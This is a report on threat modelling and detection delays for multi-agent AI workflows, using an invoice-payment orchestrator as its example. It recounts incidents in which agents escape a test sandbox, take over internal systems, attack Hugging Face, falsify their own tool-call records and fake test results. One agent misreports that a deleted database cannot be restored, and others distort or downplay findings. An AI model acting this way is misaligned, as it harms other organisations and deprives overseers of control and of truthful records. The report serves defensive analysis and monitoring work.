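For the invoice company, the facilitator could use the hijacking scenario in which the orchestrator moves suppliers' payments to a shared account. At 10:00, a supplier calls about an unpaid invoice. The facilitator asks who takes the call and what that person opens. "We'd check the log" counts as an answer only if somebody can name the log and has permission to read it. At 10:40, a clerk sees that the supplier's bank details changed last week, but nobody can tell who changed them because the login is shared. At noon, the manager decides to stop the payments,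 but the only administrator who can revoke the payment tool's login is on a plane.

The facilitator notes how long each step would take and who or what was missing. These times are only estimates, so the company should then time the steps it can safely carry out, such as revoking a login in the test copy, calling the bank's fraud line and restoring a dummy supplier's details from a backup.

It helps to run the scenario at two payment rates. Suppose the team needs two hours to trace the problem to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator is misdirecting 2% of a normal flow, the delay costs about $4,000, and waiting for a diagnosis is reasonable. If it is paying at the tool's limits, the same delay costs $6 million, so the team has to agree in advance on who may stop the payments before anyone knows the cause.

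### What automated checks catch

An automated check can examine every payment, which makes s = 100% and reduces the expected number of bad payments to 1/d. A check that recognises only half of bad payments would raise its first alert after two of them on average. Even a mediocre check would therefore help a great deal, as long as d is not zero for that error and somebody reads the alerts.

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested such a check on the hardest kind of error. They ran 100 simulated tasks repeatedly and sometimes replaced a correct tool result with a plausible wrong one. Systems without a verifier, which checks results before the system accepts them, returned wrong answers with no warning in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs, compared with 0.0% with a verifier.

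The systems without a verifier did not recover from any of the inserted errors. Some could retry a failed step or make a new plan, but no error message prompted them to do so. Their failure rates therefore mostly reflect how often the researchers inserted an error.

The verifier used the tasks' own success criteria, an advantage few companies can match. In the invoice workflow, this would mean knowing the right account for every payment. The zero shows what a check can achieve with an independent source of correct answers, and the two researchers warn against reading it as a guarantee. The verifier also raised the average number of calls per task from 1.7 to 3.1.

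In a much smaller trial, a live model chose the tools and wrote the answers. The system detected a problem in 46.7% of runs with the verifier and 20.0% without it, but there were only 30 runs of each kind. The number of successful runs rose from 29 to 30.

Other systems look for unusual behaviour instead of wrong answers. SentinelAgent represents each run as a graph of agents, tools and messages and compares it with expected paths and known attack paths. Rules check permissions, and language models look for hostile or inconsistent content. If a path looks suspicious as a whole but no single part of it does, a person decides.

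He and colleagues report that the monitor detected the attacks they staged on an email assistant and on Magentic-One. They give no miss rate, false-alarm rate or time to alert, so the company can't take a value of d from their study. They acknowledge that the monitor relies on language models, which also make mistakes. The graph would be of little use for catching an honest mix-up, because a payment to the wrong supplier follows the same path as a payment to the right one.

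Published accuracy figures can mislead when errors are rare. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of up to 98% for detectors trained on two sets of 4,275 and 894 labelled runs. In the invoice workflow, where 2% of payments are wrong, a detector that never raised an alarm would also be 98% accurate. The company needs to know what share of bad payments a detector flags and what share of good ones. If it flags 90% of the bad and 2% of the good, then on a day with eight bad payments there would be about seven true alerts and eight false ones. On a day without errors there would still be about eight false alerts, and after a few weeks a clerk may stop reading them carefully.

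Omissions are especially hard to catch. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a missing step or detail barely changes the shape of a run, because the rest looks like ordinary text and tool use. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, missing content was also the fault most likely to cause a silent failure.

Asking a language model to judge whether a run really succeeded may not solve this. The same paper cites an experiment with five judge models and five ways of prompting them. No combination scored above 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

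### Finding the agent at fault

Once somebody knows that a run has failed, finding out which agent caused the failure, and at which step, can be slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

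Language models were faster but unreliable. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in only 14.2%. Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and the models almost never found the right step in logs of 93 steps or more. The results were more useful in aggregate, because over many failures in one system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

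Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, repeated the test on part of the collection. On the longer logs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of cases, but no model found the right step in more than 39.3%. On short logs of about nine steps, the best results were 66.7% for the agent and 52.4% for the step. The percentages for the longer logs are consistent with a test set of only 28, in which case a single log changes them by almost four points.

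Zheng and colleagues also found that small models hold more information about the faulty step than they give in their answers. A simple classifier applied to one such model's internal activations identified the step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. A company can use such a classifier only with models whose internals it can inspect.

The company's choice of records also affects how well it can trace a failure to its source. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete traces, then removed parts of the traces. With complete traces, their main method identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs, these figures fell to 56% and 19%, and without the system description as well, they fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspect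 step raised accuracy for the step to 33%. These results support logging what the orchestrator read as well as what it did.

Estimating the delay is difficult partly because "at fault" has more than one meaning. Suppose the supplier-records worker returns an outdated account number, and the orchestrator pays without the clerk's confirmation it was required to wait for. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, which here is the worker's. Chen and colleagues would blame the orchestrator, because it missed a check for which it was explicitly responsible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts can reasonably disagree and keeps their separate judgements. Chen and colleagues' definition is more practical for estimating delay, since it identifies the check that should have stopped the payment.

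A company can also produce its own labelled failures. In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted known errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 9,533 failures with a known cause. Models trained on these failures became better at locating errors, both in similar runs and in Who&When. The invoice company's fault-injection tests also produce this kind of data. The company should also keep the runs in which the error did no visible harm, because a detector trained only on failures would have no examples of such errors.

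All these methods start from a run already known to have failed, so they speed up the diagnosis but don't help anyone notice the error sooner. *AgentForesight* (2026) aims to make the audit earlier, with 2,272 collected runs for auditors that judge agents while they are still working. The company can suspend the payment tool without a diagnosis, but it needs one before switching the tool back on, so that staff can first correct any false notes or bank details.

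## How long recorded incidents took to detect

Analysts can use recorded incidents as a rough check on estimates of delay, but only if they track several dates separately. The operator (the company that runs the agents) and the people harmed may notice a problem on different days, and either may wait before telling anyone. An empty cell in this table means there is no reliable date, not that the step took no time. All dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

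| Incident | First wrong act | Detection by the operator | Detection by the affected party | Notification | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal software store | 26 June | 27 June (first alert), 5 July (recognised as a takeover) | the operator itself | 6 July, to the software's maker | by 5 August |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | by 13 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
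| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | | 10 September, to the government | |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations | from April | | | | 30 July |
| Google's test | May | | | | September |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | July 2025 | | July 2025 | | July 2025 |

The Australian government learned of the access to its public health insurance (Medicare) portal 84 days after it happened. OpenAI had known since August. If it first found out that month, detection took 44 to 74 days, and another 10 to 40 days passed before the government learned of it.

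Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, and Google confirmed its May case in September. These dates don't show how long detection took, because either company could have noticed on the first day and spent the following months investigating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, is the most fully documented incident. OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly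 looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Internal data was first obtained from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, gives the detection date only as "earlier this week". But METR notes that Hugging Face reports cutting off access on 13 July, so the company must have detected the breach within three days.

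The first sign of the break-in at Hugging Face came from software that uses language models to sort security data. It took several signals together to expose the break-in. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack ran over a weekend, so Hugging Face may have lost some time because of staffing.

OpenAI took nine days to detect the incident, with help from Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. While investigating that alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental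 attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because they had been used in the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. For most of that time, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the attack, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were.

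OpenAI's investigation began with an alert triggered by the agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems. Its technical report says those actions were not part of the chain that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without them, the break-in might not have been discovered until Hugging Face traced the server name. The invoice company has a similar problem, because its monitoring covers its own systems while the missing money shows up in a supplier's accounts.

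### Earlier warnings

OpenAI's dated list of events allows several measurements of its delay, and nine days is only one. The trouble began weeks earlier in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the agents could use, where they left each other notes.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First note to other agents, 12 May | An internal team sees the notes and some forbidden internet access, around 26 May | about 2 weeks |
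| Agents gain administrator powers over the store, 26 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning of the internal network, 27 June | about a day |
| The same takeover, 26 June | Responders find that someone has administrator control, 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt store, 8 July | Alert about OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| First internal data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI finds the connection, 20 July | 9 days |

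The alert of 27 June came quickly, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They saw that the agents were using the store both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to be stopped. It is debatable whether this counts as detection, because the responders identified the behaviour correctly but misjudged its importance.

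A week later the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Responders discovered the takeover because of the crash, not a security alarm. Agents that used the store less might have kept control for longer. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it without the shared password and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight UTC.

OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at that time, although the responders on 27 June had already seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. That is a fair reading, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But these warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight than they were at the time,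 among other alerts whose number OpenAI does not give.

### From the alert to the stop

Even on 19 July, the agents kept working after the alert.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal further credentials, which they use to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
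| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

The first attempt to stop the tests came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 the next morning. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

For the invoice company, a gap of that length would cost about $11,000 if the orchestrator misdirected 2% of the normal payment flow, and nearly $17 million if it paid at the tool's limits. The company has far fewer systems to search than OpenAI, so it may be able to act faster, but it also has fewer people on call.

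Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to a model it could run on its own machines and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. A company that plans to use a language model for this work can check beforehand whether the model will analyse such logs.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, in which a model reads the agents' recorded reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

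This would be a large improvement, but OpenAI tested the claim on an incident whose signs it already knew, and it gives no figure for false alarms. The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the attack and did not prevent it, so an early alarm may not be enough. The new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitor, because the person on call no longer decides whether to carry on.

### How far to trust the dates

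OpenAI supplied most of the dates for its side of the incident. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection or response. The parts of the timeline that involve Hugging Face are better supported, because two companies with different interests describe the same sequence of events.

The start dates are less certain than the end dates. OpenAI's list repeatedly gives the "first confirmed" instance of an event, so there may have been earlier ones. The delay also depends on which event counts as the start. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions and begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the first theft of data. During those two days, the agents passed through other organisations' systems. Hugging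 Face's delay could be more than four days if counted from the start of the reconstruction.

The agents had also worked on ways to falsify their own records. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All of them were small, obvious tests, though METR could not rule out subtler falsifications. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs. Either way, an investigator who relies only on what the agents recorded could misdate the first wrong act.

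### Ordinary errors

None of the incidents so far resembles an orchestrator that confuses two suppliers. The Replit case of July 2025 comes closer, since no attacker was involved when the coding agent deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's database. A deleted database is hard to overlook, but the agent also faked test results and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. An agent's false report about its own mistake can therefore delay the repair even after someone has noticed the damage.

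Agents also made errors in METR's own investigation. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of helper agents. One of these agents left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft figure. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. No warning appeared in either case, and METR did not notice the missing data for some time.

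An agent in the attack had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. In a third error, the analysis agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent to review the episode, but it suggested that the first analysis agent had made the behaviour sound too worrying, and a person had to notice the problem.

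This is the recorded case most like the invoice workflow, because lead agents delegated the work and combined the results, and people relied on the output. METR gives no dates for the errors, so their detection time is unknown. Its investigators were looking for mistakes, which most users of such a system would not be, and they still expect that others remain. Their agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than anyone could check closely.

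### Conventional breaches

Figures for ordinary computer break-ins are much easier to find. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that in the cases it investigated in 2024, attackers had been inside a victim's systems for a median of 11 days before detection. The median was 10 days when the victim noticed the intrusion itself and 26 days when an outsider, such as the police or a supplier, reported it. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives an average of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it.

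The two figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. Mandiant's 11 days end at detection, while IBM's 241 days also include containment. Mandiant reports a median, which a few very long cases barely affect, while IBM reports an average, which such cases can raise a great deal. Both companies sell security services, but Mandiant's data come from cases that clients hired it to investigate, while IBM's come from organisations that agreed to discuss a breach.

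The Hugging Face result also depends on what is being timed. OpenAI took 9 days to detect its agents' involvement and 14 to stop all use of the main model. Hugging Face took less than three days to notice. Both companies' detection times are below Mandiant's median of 11 days, but one incident cannot show that companies notice agents faster than human intruders.

A short detection delay is also less reassuring when agents are involved. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An 11-day delay is about 20 times as long. An analyst who borrows a dwell time from conventional breaches should therefore estimate the damage from how fast the orchestrator can act, not from what an average human intruder does in that time.

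### The incidents nobody has found

Six incidents are too few to give a typical detection time. Most come from AI developers' own tests, where staff had switched off some safeguards but had far better monitoring than an ordinary accounts department. The missing safeguards could have lengthened the time to detection, while the better monitoring could have shortened it.

Not all of the incidents involved an orchestrator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work alone. One of them became a coordinator without anyone planning it, so a map drawn from the system's design would not have shown a coordinator. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it.

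The larger problem is that a list of recorded incidents contains only those that somebody found. This makes detection delays look shorter than they are, sometimes much shorter for recent incidents. Suppose 100 errors begin on the same day. Half are easy to notice and take 5 days to detect on average, and the other half take 300. Within each group, an error that hasn't been found yet has the same chance of being found each day.

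| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that began | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found within 100 days | 50 | 14 | 64 |
| Average delay among those found | 5 days | 47 days | 14 days |
| True average delay | 5 days | 300 days | 153 days |

Someone who studies the record after 100 days would report an average detection time of 14 days, less than a tenth of the true figure. Waiting longer helps, but an error that nobody finds will never enter the record. The 2026 incidents have had only a few months to be detected, so the record can't yet include the slowest detections.

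The Hugging Face case suggests what kind of incident may be missing from the record. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a dataset and a small relay program on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The events are public because OpenAI searched its records after that attack, and they might otherwise have remained unknown.

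Small errors in ordinary business workflows are also probably much more common than the public record suggests. A company must usually tell someone when its agents break into another organisation, but it can correct a wrong supplier payment without telling outsiders. Almost nothing is known about how long these small errors take to detect. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the auditor knows how many there are.

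## Ranking the weak points and deciding what to change

The map, the simulations and the seeded errors will probably leave the invoice company with more weak points than it can fix at once. To choose between them, it can estimate what each one costs in a year:

expected loss a year = failures a year × harm per hour × hours until someone stops it

Suppose that twice a year the orchestrator starts to confuse suppliers and misdirects 2% of payments, or $2,000 an hour. If the clerk takes an average of 25 working hours to find the error, each failure costs $50,000, and the two together cost $100,000 a year. Losses continue until the payments stop, so if suspending the payment tool takes another two hours, each failure costs $54,000.

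The company should multiply hourly loss by duration within each scenario before averaging or adding across scenarios. With the clerk's 5% sample, an orchestrator that misdirects every payment loses $100,000 an hour for half an hour, while one that misdirects 0.1% loses $100 an hour for 500 hours. Each costs $50,000, as does the 2% error. Averaging the three hourly losses and the three durations separately, then multiplying the two averages, would give about $6 million.

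Frequency is the least reliable of the three numbers. If nobody has seen a failure in the first six months, the rate could still be as high as six a year by the rule of three. The count also leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

### When to use a range or a worst case

For ordinary errors, a rough range of frequencies is usually enough to rank them. If the orchestrator starts to confuse suppliers one to four times a year, an error that the clerk can see costs $50,000 each time, or $50,000 to $200,000 a year. An error that the orchestrator's summary hides until the next reconciliation costs $160,000 each time, or $160,000 to $640,000 a year. The ranges overlap slightly, but if both errors come from the same confusion over names and happen equally often, the hidden one is 3.2 times as expensive whatever the frequency.

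A range doesn't solve the problem of hijacking, because an attacker chooses when to act. Past frequency is a poor guide to someone who has not yet tried, and average delays can be too low. An attacker who knows the reconciliation dates can start the day after one, so that the next is 20 working days away instead of the average 10. For hijacking, the company should therefore use the worst case its limits allow, here $24 million in a day.

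If the company doesn't know how often a worst case would happen, it can work out the frequency at which the expected loss would equal that of another weak point. Two hidden errors a year give an expected annual loss of $320,000, and a $24 million hijack would match that if it happened once in 75 years. The company then needs good reason to think such a hijack is rarer than that before ranking it lower. A test in which none of 300 hostile emails succeeded would not be enough, since that result is compatible with a success rate of 1% per email.

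Ranking weak points by the worst that could happen is no help in choosing between them, because almost any agent with a login could do something terrible in theory. It helps to count only the harm that the assumed-hijack test produced in the copy of the workflow.

### Scores in a matrix

Many companies rank risks with a matrix instead. The analyst scores severity and likelihood, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two. *Changelog* (2026), the release record of a threat-modelling playbook aligned with MAESTRO, lists a severity-by-likelihood matrix in the playbook's scoring guide. The playbook also ties the response to the rating, requiring both a preventive and a detective measure for a critical threat.

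A matrix is quick to use, and it can handle harms that are hard to value in dollars, such as a leak of suppliers' prices. But it can rank the invoice company's problems in the wrong order. Suppose a severity of 3 covers losses from $25,000 to $250,000, and 5 covers anything above $1 million. A likelihood of 4 means one to ten times a year, and 2 means once in 10 to 100 years.

| Case | Matrix score | Expected loss a year |
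|---|---|---|
| Error that the clerk can see | 3 × 4 = 12 | $100,000 |
| Error hidden by the summary | 3 × 4 = 12 | $320,000 |
| A full day's hijack | 5 × 2 = 10 | $240,000 to $2.4 million |

The matrix gives the two errors the same score and ranks the hijack last. A severity of 5 counts for less than twice as much as a 3, although the loss is at least 150 times as large. The likelihood of 2 is also a guess, because the matrix has no box for "unknown". Neither score includes how long the failure lasts, which is what the company can most easily change.

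The usual objection to dollar figures is false precision, and it is a serious one. The $160,000 looks like a measurement, but it rests on assumptions about error rates, reconciliation dates and suppliers who don't complain. Managers may also trust it more than a coloured square. The company should therefore round its figures and show the range beside them.

However, the matrix depends on the same guesses and makes them harder to check. If seeded errors show that the clerk recognises 26% of bad payments instead of 80%, the company can put the new figure into the formula. The loss from the visible error then rises from $50,000 to about $150,000, or less if the reconciliation finds it first. The gap between the two errors narrows, which shows that their order depends on how good the clerk is, whereas the matrix would still score both errors 12.

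A sensible compromise is to use the matrix for a first sort, then calculate losses for the weak points that rank near the top or whose likelihood is unknown. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by reversibility as well as by impact and likelihood. That would at least distinguish a payment from a change to a supplier record that staff can undo.

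### Three changes compared

The company can now compare possible changes by recalculating each loss. It considers doubling the clerk's sample to 10%, showing the clerk the original invoice and the supplier's database record beside each payment, and capping payments at $1 million a day.

| Change | Error the clerk can see | Error hidden by the summary | A full day's hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $160,000 | $24 million |
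| Double the sample | $25,000 | $160,000 | $24 million |
| Show the original invoice | $50,000 | $50,000 | $24 million |
| Cap payments at $1 million a day | $50,000 | $160,000 | $1 million |
| All three | $25,000 | $25,000 | $1 million |

Doubling the sample helps least, though it is probably the change most managers would think of first. The clerk can't see the hidden error on any payment, so checking more payments won't catch it. Nor does a larger sample reduce the loss from the worst hijack, because the $24 million figure assumes that nobody looks at the payments until the day is over.

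The cap should come first because it cuts the worst-day loss by $23 million and costs little. The new screen comes next because it shows the clerk the error that is now hidden.

The larger sample is worth more once the clerk has the new screen, because it then saves $25,000 on each hidden error as well as on each visible one. It means rechecking another 20 payments a day, which at three minutes each and $40 an hour costs about $10,000 over 250 working days.

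The cap resets each morning, so a hijack that lasted from one reconciliation to the next could still take $20 million. The company should therefore repeat the ranking after each change to see what now ranks first, which here is a slow hijack that stays below the cap.

The number of threats a change addresses is a poor substitute for this comparison. The Cloud Security Alliance article on MAESTRO describes a scan that produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent. The scanner ranked them partly by how many threats each would address, and securing stored data ranked high because it addressed nearly half of the threats. This method might put the cap near the bottom of the invoice company's list, since the cap addresses only one threat.

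### Four kinds of change

Most possible changes reduce the orchestrator's authority, add an independent check, make the orchestrator faster to shut down, or make its actions easier to reverse. These four kinds of change reduce different parts of the loss and fail in different ways.

| Kind of change | Example in the invoice workflow | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less authority | The supplier-records worker can no longer edit bank details | Clerks do more of the work | Staff restore the access later to save time |
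| Independent check | A clerk confirms each new account against the supplier's own records | Staff time and slower payments | The checker approves without looking, or relies on the orchestrator's data |
| Faster stop | An alarm suspends the payment tool automatically | False alarms hold up good payments | The stop misses some of the agents, or someone restarts them too soon |
| Easier reversal | Payments wait one working day before they leave | Suppliers get their money later | The reversal has never been tried |

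Reducing the agent's authority is the most dependable change, because it works even when nobody notices the failure. Its main weakness is what Huang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, calls "autonomy creep". A team finds the approvals annoying and loosens them over several months until the agent does far more than anyone agreed to. He recommends re-approving the agent's limits at regular intervals.

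An agent can also get around a restriction by using another tool. In an example from Huang, an agent that may not send external email calls a different tool that sends it. He therefore suggests writing the rule about the effect, such as "no message leaves the company", instead of naming one tool. The timing of checks matters too. In a scenario from the six agencies, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only at start-up and keeps using them, so an attacker who compromises one component can use them to manage accounts.

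Huang also describes levels of autonomy from 0, where a person always acts, to 5, and advises most companies to stay at level 1 or 2 for consequential actions. At level 2, an agent acts alone within a defined scope and passes anything outside it to a person. The invoice orchestrator operates this way and can still pay out $24 million in a day, so the level alone doesn't limit the loss. Huang separately proposes a budget that would limit the loss by halting the agent once it has spent too much or changed too many records.

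How well an independent check works depends on the reviewer's attention and information. Approving all 400 invoices a day at two minutes each would take a person more than 13 hours, and reviewers would soon develop approval fatigue and start clicking "yes" without reading. Asking for approval only when the bank details have changed would reduce this to about eight requests a day. Huang similarly recommends handling low-risk reviews in batches and showing the reviewer clear context for the risky ones. He gives no figures for how quickly attention declines, but the company can measure this by planting a few bad requests in the approval queue.

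The six agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is required. They also suggest having several agents check each other's output. This may catch random slips, but it adds little if the agents share a model and a supplier database.

A faster stop is most valuable against a runaway orchestrator, where each hour saved is worth up to $3 million. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The stop should therefore be automatic for payments at the tool's limits. An hour-long false alarm would delay about $100,000 of ordinary payments, which would be inconvenient but would seldom cause a loss. Before restarting, staff need to confirm that they have contained the problem, as US agencies recommend in guidance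 described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Making actions easier to reverse helps mainly with fast failures. Suppose every payment waits one working day, and the orchestrator can't shorten the wait. If a hijack lasts a full day and someone notices it by closing time, the company can cancel all the payments and lose nothing. The visible error takes three days to find on average, so most of the money has already gone, and the loss falls only from $50,000 to about $36,000. The loss from the hidden error falls from $160,000 to about $144,000.

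The company should practise reversing any action it expects to be able to undo, because a backup that the agents can edit may contain the same errors as the original data. The six agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which protects the evidence needed for a reversal.

### When to repeat the analysis

A change to the model, the prompt, a tool, a permission or a data source should trigger a new analysis, but the company doesn't have to start from the beginning every time.

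| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, including an update by the provider | Error and hijack-rate tests |
| Prompt or stored instructions | The tests of any rule that the prompt contains |
| Tool or its description | The map, then the assumed-hijack test |
| Permission, spending limit or shared login | The map and the ceiling |
| Data source, including a new memory store | The list of who can write to it, then the hijack-rate test for that source |

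Changes in the business should also prompt a review, even if the software stays the same. If the average invoice doubles to $4,000, the same error costs twice as much an hour. Reviews should also follow any incident or near miss, and take place on fixed dates, because slow drift may never produce one obvious change.

A few developers have tried to automate the job of noticing changes. TITO (short for "Threat In and Threat Out") is a free, open-source program that examines code each time a developer proposes a change. It looks for tools, data stores, model calls and the data that passes between them, then sorts the threats using MAESTRO and a variant of STRIDE. It compares the result with the version already in use, posts only the new or altered threats, and can block the change if one is serious enough.

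The Cloud Security Alliance article, whose writers built MAESTRO classification into TITO, describes a scan of a sample agent with five tools. In about three seconds, TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. One threat was a path from a user's message through the model to tools that could run commands and change files, with no permission check on the way. Showing developers such a path before they add the code is better than finding it in a yearly review. Comparing versions should also spare them from rereading old warnings.

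The evidence for TITO is thin, however. The article says teams change their habits when they use it, but includes no measurements of this. It also gives no count of the threats TITO missed or reported wrongly, so a clean scan is hard to interpret.

TITO also examines only code, and mainly covers MAESTRO's first three layers. Its developers plan to add warnings for out-of-date threat models, and say that covering the remaining layers will require information from running systems. The most dangerous weakness the invoice company found was a shared login that lets an agent edit bank details. That permission is in the database settings, so a code scan would probably miss it. A scan might also miss a provider's model update, because the update might not change the company's code.

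The company could cover some of these gaps with a daily check that compares the current model version, tool descriptions and permissions with the ones it last analysed. It could also recalculate the daily ceiling from the payment tool's settings. If somebody raised the $5,000 limit to $50,000, the ceiling without a cap would rise from $24 million to $240 million. A code scanner might not flag a new threat, because the payment would still follow the same path.

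### What a reviewer should ask to see

Before approving an agentic workflow, a reviewer should ask for evidence that someone did the analysis behind its threat model, because the document can look thorough even if nobody did.

| Ask for | Too weak | Good enough |
|---|---|---|
| The map | A diagram from the design document | Permissions read from the live accounts, and the $24 million calculation |
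| The tests | "Prompt injection: tested" | The number of independent attacks and runs, and what a scripted hijack achieved |
| The detection time | "Payments are monitored" | The result for every seeded error, including those nobody found |
| The stop | A written procedure | The date of the last drill, who ran it and how many minutes it took |
| The ranking | A coloured matrix | Losses as ranges, and the assumption most likely to change the order |
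| Accepted risks | None listed | A named owner and a review date for each |
| Renewal | "Reviewed annually" | The last few changes, and what the company retested after each |

The official guidance of 2025 and 2026 supports much of this list, though it is stronger on controls than on measurement. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, written with the US agency CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers threat modelling, monitoring, named responsibility and tested response procedures. It doesn't recommend measuring detection time or setting a limit on losses. This may be partly because the methods are immature. A March report on monitoring from NIST (2026) mostly surveys gaps, barriers and open questions.

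The NCSC's own interim advice of August 2026 comes closer to the first row. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice tells organisations to model threats to an agent's prompts, tools, networks and services, and to include its keys and logged-in sessions when assessing the possible damage. It also says they should be able to halt the agent immediately. The NCSC warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model, and plans to replace the advice with formal guidance.

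Singapore issued its framework for agents in January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records a revision in May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling end users to take responsibility. The reviewer's table has no row for end users, but a reviewer at the invoice company could ask whether the clerks know which mistakes the orchestrator tends to make.

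NIST's work is more scattered. In August 2025 it published a concept paper on sets of security controls adapted to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), which uses the US government's new term for AI, proposes one set for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. Only the set for predictive AI has a downloadable outline, so a reviewer can't yet use the project as a checklist for an orchestrator.

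NIST's ten principles for agent identity, published in October 2026, are more useful now. They include temporary, revocable access and a record of actions that the agent can't alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST admits that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

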